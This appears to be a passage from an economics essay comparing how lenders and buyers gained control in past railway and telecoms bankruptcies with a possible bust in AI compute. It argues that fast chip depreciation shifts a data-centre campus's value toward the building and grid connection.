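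Morgan also often required a voting trust. Shareholders handed their votes for several years to a few trustees chosen by the bankers, and the trustees could then appoint directors and stop price wars. These trusts are the best historical support for the claim that lenders gain power. The bankers' power alarmed the public, and the state eventually limited it. In 1904 the Supreme Court broke up Northern Securities, a company that Morgan and his allies had created to control competing railways. In 1906 Congress let a federal commission set maximum railway rates.

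In the telecoms bust of 2001 and 2002, a buyer with cash, rather than the lenders, took control of Global Crossing, which had built a fibre-optic network across several continents. Telecoms companies had laid far more cable than their customers needed, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, listing $22.4 billion of assets and $12.4 billion of debts. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, bought 61.5 per cent of the reorganised business for $250 million. Creditors, who had mainly wanted their money back, received most of the rest.

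The US government also influenced who bought the network. ST Telemedia had bid together with Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, but Hutchison withdrew in 2003 after American officials raised security concerns. The government approved the sale to ST Telemedia on condition that the company accept security rules for the network. Officials would probably examine the sale of a large AI cluster at least as closely, so the government could influence who acquires a bankrupt company's compute without spending public money.

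Customers may keep access to their compute when a cloud company goes bankrupt. An expert quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expects the assets to stay in use, probably under a new owner and at a new price. Trains and telephone networks also kept running after their owners failed.

### Why chips break the comparison

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, call comparisons with earlier technology booms useful but dangerous. They see large public companies with solid earnings alongside speculative data-centre projects and very highly valued developers. The biggest owners of compute could well survive an AI bust and buy assets that others have to sell, whereas in the 1890s the railways themselves went bankrupt.

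Chips also lose value much faster than track or fibre. A well-maintained railway line can carry trains for many decades. Fibre also lasts a long time, and its owner can make it carry more data by replacing the equipment at each end. Global Crossing's cables lost little of their capacity during the firm's almost two years in bankruptcy. Chips that halve in value every two years would have lost about half their value in that time. Rents for Nvidia's H100 fell at roughly that pace, dropping 57 per cent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, according to a SemiAnalysis index cited by Feeley.

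What a creditor holds therefore changes with time. The 200-megawatt campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example starts with $2.6 billion of buildings and power infrastructure and $5.6 billion of equipment. If the buildings keep their value and the equipment halves in value every two years,

site's share of total value after t years = 2.6 ÷ (2.6 + 5.6 × 0.71ᵗ)

The grid connection and the building make up 32 per cent of the total value at the start and about 65 per cent after four years, when they are worth more than the chips. Feeley similarly calls the chip "the consumable" and the megawatt "the collateral".

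Morgan could take over a bankrupt railway and run trains on its old track for years. A lender that takes over a four-year-old data-centre campus can earn some rent from the ageing chips, but it has to spend billions on new ones to compete for frontier developers. If it cannot or will not spend that much, it has to sell to someone who can, most likely a company that can still borrow cheaply.
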